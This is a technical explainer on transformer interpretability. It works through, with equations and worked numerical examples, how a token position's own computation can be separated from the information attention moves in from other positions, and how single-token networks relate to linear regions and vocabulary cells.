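# Separating a token's own-position computation from information moved in by attention

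## How a transformer updates one position

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. Each layer revises the vector at each position, based partly on that vector alone and partly on information that an operation called attention brings in from the rest of the text. Separating these two parts of the revision is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute.

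Take the prompt "The capital of France is", with each word as one token. A competent model continues with "Paris", and it computes that prediction from the vector at the fifth position, where the token is "is". Nothing in the word "is" favours Paris, so attention must have moved information about capitals and France to the fifth position, and some computation along the way must have turned that information into the name of a city. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) represents the contrast as two paths through the layers, one for the single token "is" and one for the whole prompt. To separate the token's own contribution from what attention moved in, we need to know how much of the change in the vector at "is" would have happened from its own position alone.

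### One layer, in order

The *hidden vector*, or residual stream, at a position is the vector the network keeps there after a given layer. Here $h_i$ is the hidden vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer. Before the first layer, it is the token's embedding, a vector from a learned table. The models discussed here are decoders, so each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) goes through the layer in the order of its computation, and the equations below follow it with small changes of notation.

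The layer first normalises:

$$\hat h_i = \mathrm{Norm}(h_i)$$

LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods compute these statistics from the entries of one vector.

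Attention comes next. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A head computes three shorter vectors at every position, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q\hat h_i,\qquad k_i = W_K\hat h_i,\qquad v_i = W_V\hat h_i$$

The matrices are the same at every position. So far nothing has crossed from one position to another. The crossing begins when the head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

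$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad j\le i$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query. The weights are positive and sum to one. The weight $a_{ii}$, which a position gives to itself, is its *self-weight*. The first position, "The", has only one source, so its self-weight is 1 in every head, whatever the query and key are. At "is", the weight is divided among five sources.

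The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. Because both steps are linear, one can apply $W_O$ to each value first. This gives every source position a *projected value* $p_j$, the vector that the head would add if it gave that source its full weight. The attention update $u_i$ is a weighted sum of projected values over all heads:

$$p_j = W_O W_V\hat h_j,\qquad u_i = \sum_{\text{heads}}\ \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,p_j$$

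Real code usually concatenates the outputs of all heads and multiplies the result by one large matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the sum above. This form also separates two steps that the usual code combines. The weights $a_{ij}$ determine which positions a head takes information from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it takes from each source vector and how that information is represented when added at the destination.

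A large weight need not mean a large contribution, since $p_j$ may be short. The standard example is the *attention sink*, a position, usually the first, that receives much attention weight but whose projected value adds little to the output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the first token's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head.

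Two additions complete the layer. The first is the residual connection: the layer adds the attention update to the vector that came in, and does not replace it. The sum goes through a second normalisation and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the layer adds that result as well:

$$m_i = h_i + u_i,\qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = m_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(m_i))$$

An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Many recent models use a gated variant that computes two such intermediate vectors and multiplies them entry by entry. MLPs are strongly nonlinear and hold a large fraction of a model's parameters.

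Actual models depart from this scheme in several ways, most of which don't matter here. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the common ones. Rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which changes the attention weights but not the values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values. Local attention limits some layers to a fixed window of preceding positions, so every weight outside the window is zero. Some models also normalise the outputs of attention and the MLP, again one position at a time.

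The Pythia models differ from the equation above in a way that matters for tracking where information comes from. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, these models compute attention and MLP in parallel, so the MLP receives $h_i$ instead of $m_i$. Information that attention brings in at one layer therefore reaches an MLP only at the next layer.

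### What can cross from one position to another

Only the sum over $j$ involves vectors from more than one position. Normalisation, the query, key and value matrices, the residual addition and the MLP all take the vector at position $i$ and return a vector at position $i$. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing attention heads as moving information between residual streams and MLPs as computing within one.

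Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this observation in a short proof in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*. Consider a model run on two prompts that differ in one place, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The hidden vectors at "is" start out identical because the embedding depends only on the token and its position. Suppose they are still identical when they enter some layer, and the attention updates at "is" are also identical in that layer. Then every remaining operation at "is" receives the same input in both runs and returns the same output, so the vectors leave the layer identical. The vectors can therefore first differ only in a layer where the attention updates at "is" differ.

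The same proof splits the difference between the two attention updates into three sums. The direct sum comes from the changed position, "France" or "Italy". The indirect sum comes from positions whose vectors picked up the change in an earlier layer. The reweighting sum comes from positions whose vectors are unchanged but whose attention weights differ, because a different key at position four changes the other positions' softmax shares. In the first layer, the difference at "is" contains only the direct and reweighting sums. From the second layer on, the vector at "is" has also changed, so its own projected value contributes to the indirect sum.

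How strongly can a source position affect a later one? Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, needed an answer for a practical reason: their tool works out which of the inputs that a program pastes into a prompt actually reach the model's output. For one head, with $o_i$ its output and $\bar o_i$ the weighted average of values before multiplication by $W_O$, they derive for $j<i$

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial \hat h_j} = a_{ij}\,W_O\left[\,W_V + \frac{(v_j-\bar o_i)\,q_i^{\top}W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\right]$$

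The first term in the brackets is the value channel, through which a change in the source changes the material the head carries. The second is the key channel, through which a change in the source changes the attention weights. (If one records the weights of a real forward pass and treats them as constants, the second term disappears and the head becomes linear in the values.) Both terms are multiplied by $a_{ij}$. Xu and colleagues chain the bound through the layers to prove that a small change at one position has no effect at another unless a path of nonzero attention weights connects them. They checked the proof in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematics mechanically.

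The result covers only small changes. The same authors construct a head that gives a source a weight of about $2\times10^{-9}$ on the actual prompt, but different content at that source would raise its weight almost to 1 and flip the output. Real prompts seem to stay far from this extreme case. In Qwen3-8B, each of the 11,746 inputs that the output used received at least 1% of the attention weight in 11 or more heads.

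Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions, so attention weights alone cannot fully account for that movement. A state-space layer such as Mamba2 keeps a running summary of the text, and each position both writes to the summary and sets how fast its older contents decay. Xu and colleagues show that a position can therefore affect later ones in two ways. What it writes is carried forward with a definite weight, much as a value is under attention. Its decay setting can also shrink everything that earlier positions wrote, regardless of how much later positions take from what this position wrote.

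### Computed on the spot or fetched

Elhage and colleagues start with a transformer with no layers, the extreme case of processing each position on its own. It goes straight from the token's embedding to the prediction. Since it cannot move information between positions, the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A full transformer also contains this direct path, and its MLPs and attention heads add their contributions to it.

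"From its own position alone" needs a definition because the position of "is" takes part in its own attention update. In the prompt, each head assigns some fraction of that position's attention weight to the position itself, but if the token stood alone, that fraction would be 1. The answer changes, sometimes greatly, depending on whether one multiplies the position's projected value by the actual self-weight or by 1. It also depends on whether one counts the vector that the residual connection carries through unchanged.

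Interpretability researchers often find *features*, directions in the hidden vector that respond to some recognisable property of the text, and then want to know where a feature came from. To trace this, Dunefsky and colleagues replace an MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to imitate the MLP while keeping few of its units active at once, and treat each unit as a feature. Suppose such a feature is active at "is" in a late layer. An earlier feature at the same position contributes its activation times a fixed number, the dot product between the vector the earlier feature writes and the vector the later one responds to. Material from position $j$ contributes through an attention head, by $a_{ij}$ times the dot product between the source's projected value and the vector the later feature responds to. Tracing backwards, one finds at every layer some contributions from the same position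 and some from other positions.

Some features need no information from other positions. In the first MLP of GPT2-small, Dunefsky and colleagues found one that the embeddings of "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski" activate directly, so the current token largely accounts for it. In a blind reading of 50 transcoder features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 and judged 6 of those context-free, meaning that each appeared to fire on a single token without any evident dependence on context. They also examined 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, another tool for extracting features, at the input of the same MLP. They could interpret 38 and judged 16 of those context-free. The count evidently depends a good deal on the tool, so it is at best a rough measure of how much a middle layer relies on the current token.

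### Own position is not own token

After the first layer, the vector at a position is no longer only about that position's token. Elhage and colleagues avoid calling it an embedding because they believe that the residual stream "often dedicates subspaces to tokens other than the present token". *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a worked example small enough to check by hand. Its context has three positions, associated with "refund", "order" and "please", and the attention weights at the last one are 30.9%, 44.0% and 25.1%. After a single attention operation, about three quarters of the weight at "please" has gone to the other two positions, and the next layer takes the resulting mixture as that position's vector.

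Suppose that, in the earlier prompt, heads in layer 10 move information about France to the position of "is", and the MLP in layer 11 turns it into something close to "Paris". (The layer numbers are invented.) The layer 11 update is entirely own-position computation, since the MLP takes input only from that position, but it would not have happened without the word "France". A late layer can therefore have a high own-position share and still depend entirely on context. Own-position computation can even remove information that attention moved in. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose $W_O W_V$ has large negative eigenvalues. They suggest, only as a possible interpretation, that these heads subtract what earlier layers wrote.

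Whether a model fetches an answer from another position or computes it at the current one can also depend on timing. A head in layer 10 can only read the other positions' vectors as they are at the start of that layer. If the vector at "France" doesn't contain "Paris" until layer 15, that head cannot fetch it, and the model may have to repeat the computation at "is". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes this duplication as a constraint of the architecture.

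The vectors at source positions are mixed too. By the second layer, the vector at "France" may already contain material from "capital", so "is" receives more than the word "France" from position four. Xu and colleagues found that on Qwen3-8B, the direct route, a single hop from the input to a position that predicts output, accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing that input, which leaves a fair amount for longer routes. But a decoder position never has access to later ones, so the projected values that arrive at "is" from the first four positions contain nothing of the token "is". That token affects the material from elsewhere only through its query and key, which help to set the weights.

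## Splitting an attention update exactly when the attention weights are held fixed

The word "is" can influence what attention brings to its position only by helping to set the attention weights. If we record those weights during a real forward pass and then treat them as constants, we no longer need the softmax, and each head becomes a weighted sum with known coefficients. We can split that sum exactly into a part from the current position and a part from all other positions. There are two reasonable ways to do this, and they can give very different answers.

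### Recording the weights

Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea in their 2021 framework as a thought experiment. Run a model once and save each head's attention pattern, the full table of weights between positions. Then run it again, using the saved patterns instead of computing new ones. In a one-layer model without MLPs, and with normalisation left aside, the second run makes the output scores a linear function of the input tokens. They write a head as

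$$h(x) = (A\otimes W_OW_V)\cdot x$$

where $x$ holds the vectors of all positions, the saved pattern $A$ mixes positions, and $W_OW_V$ acts on each vector separately. If two later positions give the same source the same weight, the head adds the same vector at both.

Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, draws the same computation as a diagram and checks that an attention block is linear when the attention pattern is fixed. The block uses the incoming vector twice, as input to the heads and in the residual connection. Multiplying two copies of a vector together can produce a nonlinear result, but with the pattern fixed, the block only adds them.

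### Two definitions of the own-position part

With recorded weights, the update from the previous section separates into two sums:

$$u_i \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{heads}} a_{ii}\,p_i}_{S_i}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\,p_j}_{T_i}$$

This is the *actual-weight split*. $S_i$ is the own-position part, the position's own projected value multiplied by the self-weight the model actually used, and $T_i$ is the transported part. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, wrote out this split for BERT and RoBERTa, models that learn to fill in blanked-out words. Positions in these models can attend to text on both sides, so the transported sum runs over every $j\neq i$. Kobayashi and colleagues also include the residual vector $h_i$ in the own-position part, making it $S_i+h_i$,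 and compare the lengths of the two parts to measure how much context a layer mixes in.

Ma and Wolfinger start from a different question: what would the layer have added if the position had attended only to itself? Every self-weight would then be 1, and the attention update would be

$$R_i=\sum_{\text{heads}} p_i$$

They call the difference between the real update and this one a displacement, and they build a theory on it in which context pushes a token's vector off the path that a single-token network would have given it. Taking $R_i$ as the own-position part gives the *full-self-attention reference*. The displacement follows by subtraction:

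$$D_i \;=\; u_i-R_i \;=\; S_i+T_i-R_i \;=\; T_i-\sum_{\text{heads}}(1-a_{ii})\,p_i$$

So the displacement combines the material that attention imports, $T_i$, with a removal of the position's own projected value, in proportion to the weight that each head gave to other positions. This removal is rarely small. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the heads of BERT-base give other positions 97.1% of their attention weight on average, so the factor $1-a_{ii}$ is close to 1 there.

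The weights in each head sum to one, which means that $1-a_{ii}$ equals the total weight on the other positions. Substituting that total gives a second form of the same formula:

$$D_i=\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_{j<i}a_{ij}\,(p_j-p_i)$$

Each other position contributes to $D_i$ its own projected value minus the current position's projected value, both scaled by the same attention weight. A source whose projected value is nearly zero therefore contributes almost nothing to $T_i$ but can contribute a lot to $D_i$.

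Both definitions give zero context effect when every self-weight is 1, as at the first position. Otherwise, the difference between them depends on the self-weights and on the length and direction of the own projected values. For example, if two heads have own projected values $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, with self-weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the own-position part is zero under the reference, because the two values cancel, but $(0.8,0)$ under the actual-weight split. The "removal" inside the displacement therefore adds $(0.8,0)$.

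### A worked example

Consider one head, with no normalisation and no biases. The hidden vector at the current position is $(2,0)$. There are three sources:

| Source | Projected value | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Current position | $(1,\ 0)$ | 0.05 |
| A context word | $(0,\ 2)$ | 0.15 |
| An attention sink | $(-0.1,\ 0)$ | 0.80 |

The update is

$$0.05\,(1,0)+0.15\,(0,2)+0.80\,(-0.1,0)=(-0.03,\ 0.3)$$

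The two definitions divide it as follows, with the residual vector left out of both own-position parts:

| | Own-position part | Rest of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Actual-weight split | $(0.05,\ 0)$ | $(-0.08,\ 0.3)$ |
| Full-self-attention reference | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(-1.03,\ 0.3)$ |

Both rows add up to the same update, but the transported part has a length of about 0.31 and the displacement has a length of about 1.07. Nearly all of the difference lies along the first coordinate, where the displacement is $-1.03$. Of this, $-0.08$ came from the sink, and $-0.95$ reflects the part of the token's own projected value that the head left out because its self-weight was less than 1. The displacement alone might suggest that the context made a large negative contribution to the first coordinate, although no other position contributed much there.

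The swap form shows where the discrepancy arises. The context word contributes $0.15\,(-1,2)=(-0.15,0.3)$ to the displacement, and the sink contributes $0.80\,(-1.1,0)=(-0.88,0)$. The sink contributes the most, even though its projected value is a tenth as long as the token's own.

After the residual addition, the vector is $(1.97,0.3)$. With full self-attention it would have been $(3,0)$. Both definitions are valid. The actual-weight split breaks down what the head added, while the reference compares it with what a different attention pattern would have added. A percentage described as "due to context" means little unless the reader knows which definition produced it.

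### Normalisation and biases

In a decoder that normalises before attention, the first normalisation does not mix positions within a layer, because $\hat h_i$ depends only on $h_i$. Ma and Wolfinger's printed formula multiplies the hidden vector directly by the value and output matrices. For a model that normalises first, the formula needs $\hat h_i$ instead, as in the projected values here.

Trouble starts when a normalisation receives a sum of own-position and transported material, as the one before the MLP does. Dividing by the standard deviation is a nonlinear operation, because the standard deviation depends on the whole sum. BERT applies LayerNorm right after the residual addition, so Kobayashi and colleagues had to deal with this directly. If the input is $y=\sum_k y_k$, they write

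$$\mathrm{LN}(y)=\sum_k \frac{y_k-\mathrm{mean}(y_k)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma\;+\;\beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is already linear. The important choice is $s(y)$, the standard deviation of the whole input, which divides every part. Once we record that number from the real run and keep it fixed, normalisation distributes over the parts, and the parts add up exactly.

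The worked example shows why both parts must be divided by the same scale. Suppose the vector $(1.97,0.3)$ now goes through RMSNorm with a learned scale of 1. Its root mean square is about 1.41, so the output is about $(1.40,0.21)$. If we count the residual vector as own-position material, the actual-weight split before normalisation is $(2.05,0)$ for the own-position part and $(-0.08,0.3)$ for the transported part. Dividing both by 1.41 gives about $(1.45,0)$ and $(-0.06,0.21)$, which add up to the output apart from rounding. If we instead divided each part by its own root mean square, the transported part would grow to $(-0.36,1.37)$, and the sum would be $(1.05,1.37)$ instead of $(1.40,0.21)$.

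However, the normalised own-position part now depends on context, because the context helped set the scale. The same is true of the full-self-attention reference, whose own-position part, $(3,0)$, becomes about $(2.13,0)$ when divided by the recorded scale. A network in which the token attended only to itself would have used its own scale and produced $(1.41,0)$. After a normalisation, the same vector generally cannot be both a term in an exact sum at the recorded scale and the true output of the single-token network.

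Biases are less of a problem, but the split still has to assign them. Elhage and colleagues note that a model without biases can imitate one with them if we add a coordinate that always equals 1, and Taylor does the same. This makes the layer strictly linear but doesn't determine which part a bias belongs to. Kobayashi and colleagues keep the value bias inside each projected value. Because a head's weights sum to one, the head then adds this bias exactly once, wherever it attends. Under the actual-weight split, a fraction $1-a_{ii}$ of the bias counts as transported, although it contains no information about any other position. Under the reference, the bias cancels from every difference $p_j-p_i$ and belongs entirely to the own-position part.

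A bias that the layer adds after combining the heads belongs to no source. It cancels from the displacement because both updates include it, and it is best listed separately in the actual-weight split. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the LayerNorm shift $\beta$ on the grounds that it belongs to neither effect. In a model that normalises before attention, the shift passes through the value matrix, so it behaves like a value bias.

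### Why an MLP has no unique split

The vector that enters an MLP already contains information that attention moved in from other positions, and we may want to know how much of the MLP's output to attribute to that information. Kobayashi and colleagues leave the MLP out of their analysis, and Taylor says that including it "would require some kind of linearization".

A single MLP unit shows the problem. Suppose it applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, to $-x_1+10x_2$. If we skip normalisation again, the vector $(1.97,0.3)$ gives 1.03. The own-position part $(2.05,0)$ contributes $-2.05$ to the sum and the transported part contributes $3.08$. It is unclear how much of the output, 1.03, came from the token's own position.

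If we start with the own-position part, ReLU returns 0, so the token's own share is 0, and adding the transported part raises the output to 1.03. If we start with the transported part, the output is 3.08, and adding the own-position part lowers it to 1.03, so the own share is $-2.05$. Averaging over the two orders gives an own share of about $-1.03$. In all three cases, the own and transported shares sum to 1.03.

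We can remove the choice by fixing the gate. A ReLU unit is either open, passing its input through, or closed. If we record that this unit was open and treat that setting as a constant, the unit is linear and the own share is $-2.05$. As with fixed attention weights, the result is exact given the recorded setting. However, the own-position part gets this share of the output even though it would have left the gate closed without the transported material.

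Even then, the output of a smooth activation function can be split in more than one way. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Holding $\Phi(z)$ fixed at its recorded value attributes about $-1.7$ to the token's own position in the example. Replacing the curve with its tangent line attributes about $-2.2$ to it and leaves a constant that belongs to neither part. In the gated MLPs of many recent models, one intermediate vector multiplies another. The natural choice is to fix the one that passes through the nonlinear function, but this is still a convention because both vectors depend on the same input.

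Other methods use a different rule. *LIG* (2026) uses integrated gradients, which move the input gradually from a baseline to its real value and add up the derivatives along the way. It computes one set of contributions through attention and another through the MLP of BERT, multiplies them head by head, and looks for versions whose result is close to the contributions computed across the whole layer at once. The algebra does not guarantee that the two will match. *DePass* (2025) carries separate components of the hidden vectors through the attention, normalisation and MLP of each decoder layer. Any such method needs a rule for what each component receives at a nonlinear step.

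The full-self-attention reference avoids the choice if we only need a difference between two runs. Given the vector $(3,0)$, the unit above returns zero, so context accounts for the whole 1.03. This difference is well defined for any MLP, but it no longer divides into contributions from individual source positions.

Chen and colleagues partially test how much accuracy linearising the later computation loses. They change one span of a prompt and predict the effect on each response token by multiplying the change in the span's attention contributions by a derivative, which stands in for everything the network does afterwards. On Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted sizes track the true ones well, with median rank correlations within a response of 0.85 to 0.94, so linearisation seems good enough to find where an effect is large. The predicted sign of the total effect is less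 reliable. For spans that state a rule, it is correct in 77.1% of Qwen's responses and 91.4% of Llama's.

### The current token helps choose what it receives

Splitting the update with the attention weights held fixed shows where the update came from, given how much each head attended to each position. It does not show how each head computed those weights, which depend partly on the current position's own query.

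Through an attention head, the current token controls how strongly the head attends to a source token, but not what the source adds to the scores at a given attention weight. Elhage and colleagues found an example in one-layer models, where a head can learn that "keep ... in" should be followed by "mind" and "keep ... at" by "bay". The source "keep" favors the same next words whether the current token is "in" or "at", so a head that raises "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". They observed errors of this sort frequently.

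Changing the query at the current position can greatly change the transported part. In the worked example, suppose an experimenter edits only the query, so that the context word's score before the softmax rises by 2 and the other two scores stay the same. The weights become about 0.03, 0.57 and 0.41, and the transported part changes from $(-0.08,0.3)$ to about $(-0.04,1.13)$. The projected values and the vectors at other positions stay the same. Under the actual-weight split, the whole change still counts as transported, which correctly describes where the material came from, even though the edit that caused the change was at the current position.

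Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, give the general form for small changes. The derivative that Xu and colleagues derived covers a change at an earlier position, which can act through its value and its key. A change at the current position has a third route, through the query. In the notation used here, with $o_i$ the output of one head,

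$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial \hat h_i}=\underbrace{a_{ii}W_OW_V}_{\text{value}}+\underbrace{W_OW_V\,C_i\,\frac{W_K^{\top}W_Q}{\sqrt{d_k}}}_{\text{query}}+\underbrace{a_{ii}W_OW_V(\hat h_i-\bar h_i)\frac{q_i^{\top}W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}}}_{\text{key}}$$

Here $\bar h_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\hat h_j$ is the attention-weighted mean of the source vectors, and $C_i=\sum_j a_{ij}(\hat h_j-\bar h_i)(\hat h_j-\bar h_i)^{\top}$ is their attention-weighted covariance, which measures how much they differ from one another. Holding the attention weights fixed keeps the value term and drops the other two.

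The self-weight multiplies the value and key terms but not the query term, so a position that gives itself almost no weight can still strongly affect its own update through its query. $C_i$ limits this effect. If all the attended vectors were identical, moving weight among them would change nothing. If they differ along only a few directions, the query can change the output along at most that many directions.

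Do and Thai show that the omitted terms can reverse a conclusion. A small difference between two hidden vectors may shrink when the weights are fixed and grow when the model recomputes them. They derive a test for whether any directions at a given point produce this reversal. They report confirming the test's predictions in pretrained models of four architectures by making small changes to hidden vectors and running the models forward. They also report that random search often misses the directions where the reversal is most severe. The existence of these reversals does not establish how often the hidden-vector differences between ordinary prompts lie along such directions.

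### Comparing two runs

Derivatives describe small changes. To compare two whole prompts, one can subtract one attention update from the other. For a single head and source, with primes marking the other run,

$$a_{ij}p_j-a'_{ij}p'_j=\underbrace{a'_{ij}(p_j-p'_j)}_{\text{changed value}}+\underbrace{(a_{ij}-a'_{ij})\,p_j}_{\text{changed weight}}$$

This identity is exact, but it isn't the only exact split. Suppose a source's projected value grows from $(0,2)$ to $(0,3)$ while its weight rises from 0.15 to 0.20, so its contribution doubles from $(0,0.3)$ to $(0,0.6)$. The formula above assigns 0.15 of the increase to the value and 0.15 to the weight. Changing the weight first assigns 0.20 to the value and 0.10 to the weight. The split is unambiguous for a source whose vector is the same in both runs, since only its weight can have changed.

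Chen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by grouping the sources into the direct, indirect and reweighting sums introduced earlier. In that order, the difference between two attention updates is

$$\Delta u_i=\Delta B_i+\Delta I_i+\Delta W_i$$

Only $\Delta W_i$ comes purely from changes in the attention weights, because the vectors it sums are the same in both runs. The direct and indirect sums combine changes in the values with any changes in the weights on those positions.

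They measured how much of a prompt's effect each sum accounts for. Their prompt pairs differ in one span, which either states a rule (answer in JSON or as a Markdown list, for instance) or provides evidence (the year is 2024 or 2029). They calculated how much changing the span shifts the probability of a fixed response, then inserted one sum at a time from one run into the other. The direct sum alone recovered a median of 73.5% to 93.9% of the shift, depending on the model and the type of span. Reweighting recovered between 0.0% and 1.9%.

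The experiment shows that when a span's content changes but its role stays the same, very little of the effect comes from shifting attention among positions whose vectors have not changed. It doesn't show that attention weights hardly matter in general or that fixing them loses almost nothing, because the direct sum includes any change in the weight on the edited span itself. The two prompts also have the same structure and end with the same response tokens, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the current token is a different word with a different query.

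The balance between direct and indirect transport also depends on the output token. When Chen and colleagues removed the contribution of an evidence span during generation, 84% to 87% of the first changes in wording came before the model stated the fact. Those early changes came mainly through the indirect terms, from positions that already contained some information from the evidence. At the token where the model states the fact, removing only the evidence span's direct term changed the chosen fact far more often than removing the direct term of a non-evidence span.

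## The piecewise-linear theory of a single-token network displaced by context

The full-self-attention reference sets every head's attention weight from a position to itself to 1. This removes the influence of the rest of the prompt, so the layers become one fixed function that takes a vector and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. The actual-weight split lacks this advantage because the factor that multiplies a position's own projected value changes from prompt to prompt. Ma and Wolfinger build a geometric theory on the fixed function. They divide the space of hidden vectors into regions according to the token the function would predict. Context can then move a vector from one region into another.

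### Linear regions

The theory starts from a familiar property of networks with ReLU units. Consider three units that share two inputs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and the three lines cut the plane into seven pieces. Of the eight on-off combinations, one never occurs, because two negative inputs cannot add up to more than 1. Within each piece the layer is an affine map, meaning it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, and the map changes when the input crosses a line. For example, at $(2,3)$ all three units are on, and the layer returns $(x_1,\ x_2,\ x_1+x_2-1)$. At $(2,-3)$ only the first unit is on, and the layer returns $(x_1,0,0)$.

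Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, define a *linear region* as a largest connected set of inputs on which the network is linear, up to an added constant. One layer of $n$ units with $d$ inputs has at most $\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$ regions, which gives $1+3+3=7$ for the example. A second layer switches along lines that are straight in the space of the first layer's outputs but bend in the original plane wherever they cross a boundary from the first layer. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, calculate that a second layer of three units can raise the maximum from 7 to 49. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ regions, one for each on-off combination.

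Actual networks seem to stay far below that limit. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a network with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units. Its experiments suggest that the total also stays far below exponential after training. Even so, the regions can be so small that few inputs share one. For a small two-layer transformer, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that 220,738 sampled inputs produced 67,313 different on-off patterns in the first MLP and 145,834 in the second, or about 3.3 and 1.5 inputs per pattern. A region that holds one or two of the sampled inputs can hardly represent a concept, so any theory that gives regions a meaning has to group them.

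### A transformer with one token

When a position attends only to itself, its self-weight is 1 whatever the query and key are, so rotary embeddings have no effect either. With normalisation left out, attention and its residual connection reduce to

$$A(h)=h+\sum_{\text{heads}}W_OW_V\,h$$

which is one fixed matrix applied to $h$.

An MLP with ReLU units multiplies its input $m$ by a matrix $B_r$ and adds a vector $c_r$ whenever $m$ lies in region $r$. The residual connection changes the result to $(I+B_r)m+c_r$, which is still affine. Composing affine maps gives another affine map, so the whole chain, from the embedding through every layer to the vocabulary scores, is a single affine map on each region. This is Ma and Wolfinger's single-token theorem. It also covers the part of the network that starts at a later layer, which they need to interpret hidden vectors midway through. The argument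 also holds for the Pythia models, where attention and MLP run in parallel, because the sum of an affine map and a piecewise-affine map is piecewise affine.

Every decoder runs this network at its first position, where other tokens never update the vector, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. With two or more tokens the theorem fails, because the attention weights vary smoothly with the hidden vectors. Su and Liu show that polyhedral regions return if we hold the keys fixed and make the softmax infinitely sharp, so that each head takes only its highest-scoring source. The space of queries then splits into one region for each source that can score highest. Ordinary softmax gives the same source the most weight but mixes in the others. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed linear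 regions as a basic unit for interpreting networks, and it listed attention as an open problem because attention makes positions interact multiplicatively. Ma and Wolfinger deal with this problem by keeping the interaction out of the fixed network and adding its effect separately.

### Vocabulary cells and region labels

The unembedding layer gives each vocabulary token $j$ a score $w_j\cdot z+b_j$, where $z$ is the network's final vector. (Most current models have no bias $b_j$.) The vectors for which token $j$ scores highest form that token's cell. Two tokens' scores are equal along a hyperplane, so each cell is a convex polyhedron, often an unbounded one.

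Ma and Wolfinger describe these cells as a Laguerre-Voronoi diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to its nearest centre. The Laguerre version also gives each centre a weight, which it subtracts from the squared distance. With centre $c_j=\tfrac12 w_j$ and weight $\nu_j=b_j+\tfrac14\|w_j\|^2$,

$$\|z-c_j\|^2-\nu_j=\|z\|^2-(w_j\cdot z+b_j)$$

The term $\|z\|^2$ is the same for every token, so the token with the smallest left-hand side has the highest score. The diagram is therefore exactly equivalent to the top-token rule.

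Ma and Wolfinger also say that there are as many cells as vocabulary tokens, but a cell can be empty. Without biases, a token can never score highest if its vector $w_j$ lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for such tokens, using an exact test that also handles biases. They found some in 13 of the 143 translation models and none in the seven language models. The affected tokens were rare and noisy, so this exception probably matters little.

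To label a hidden vector from an earlier layer, we run it through the rest of the single-token network and check which cell it lands in. If $G^{(\ell)}$ is the single-token network from layer $\ell$ to the vocabulary scores, the label of $h$ is

$$C(h)=\arg\max_j\,G^{(\ell)}_j(h)$$

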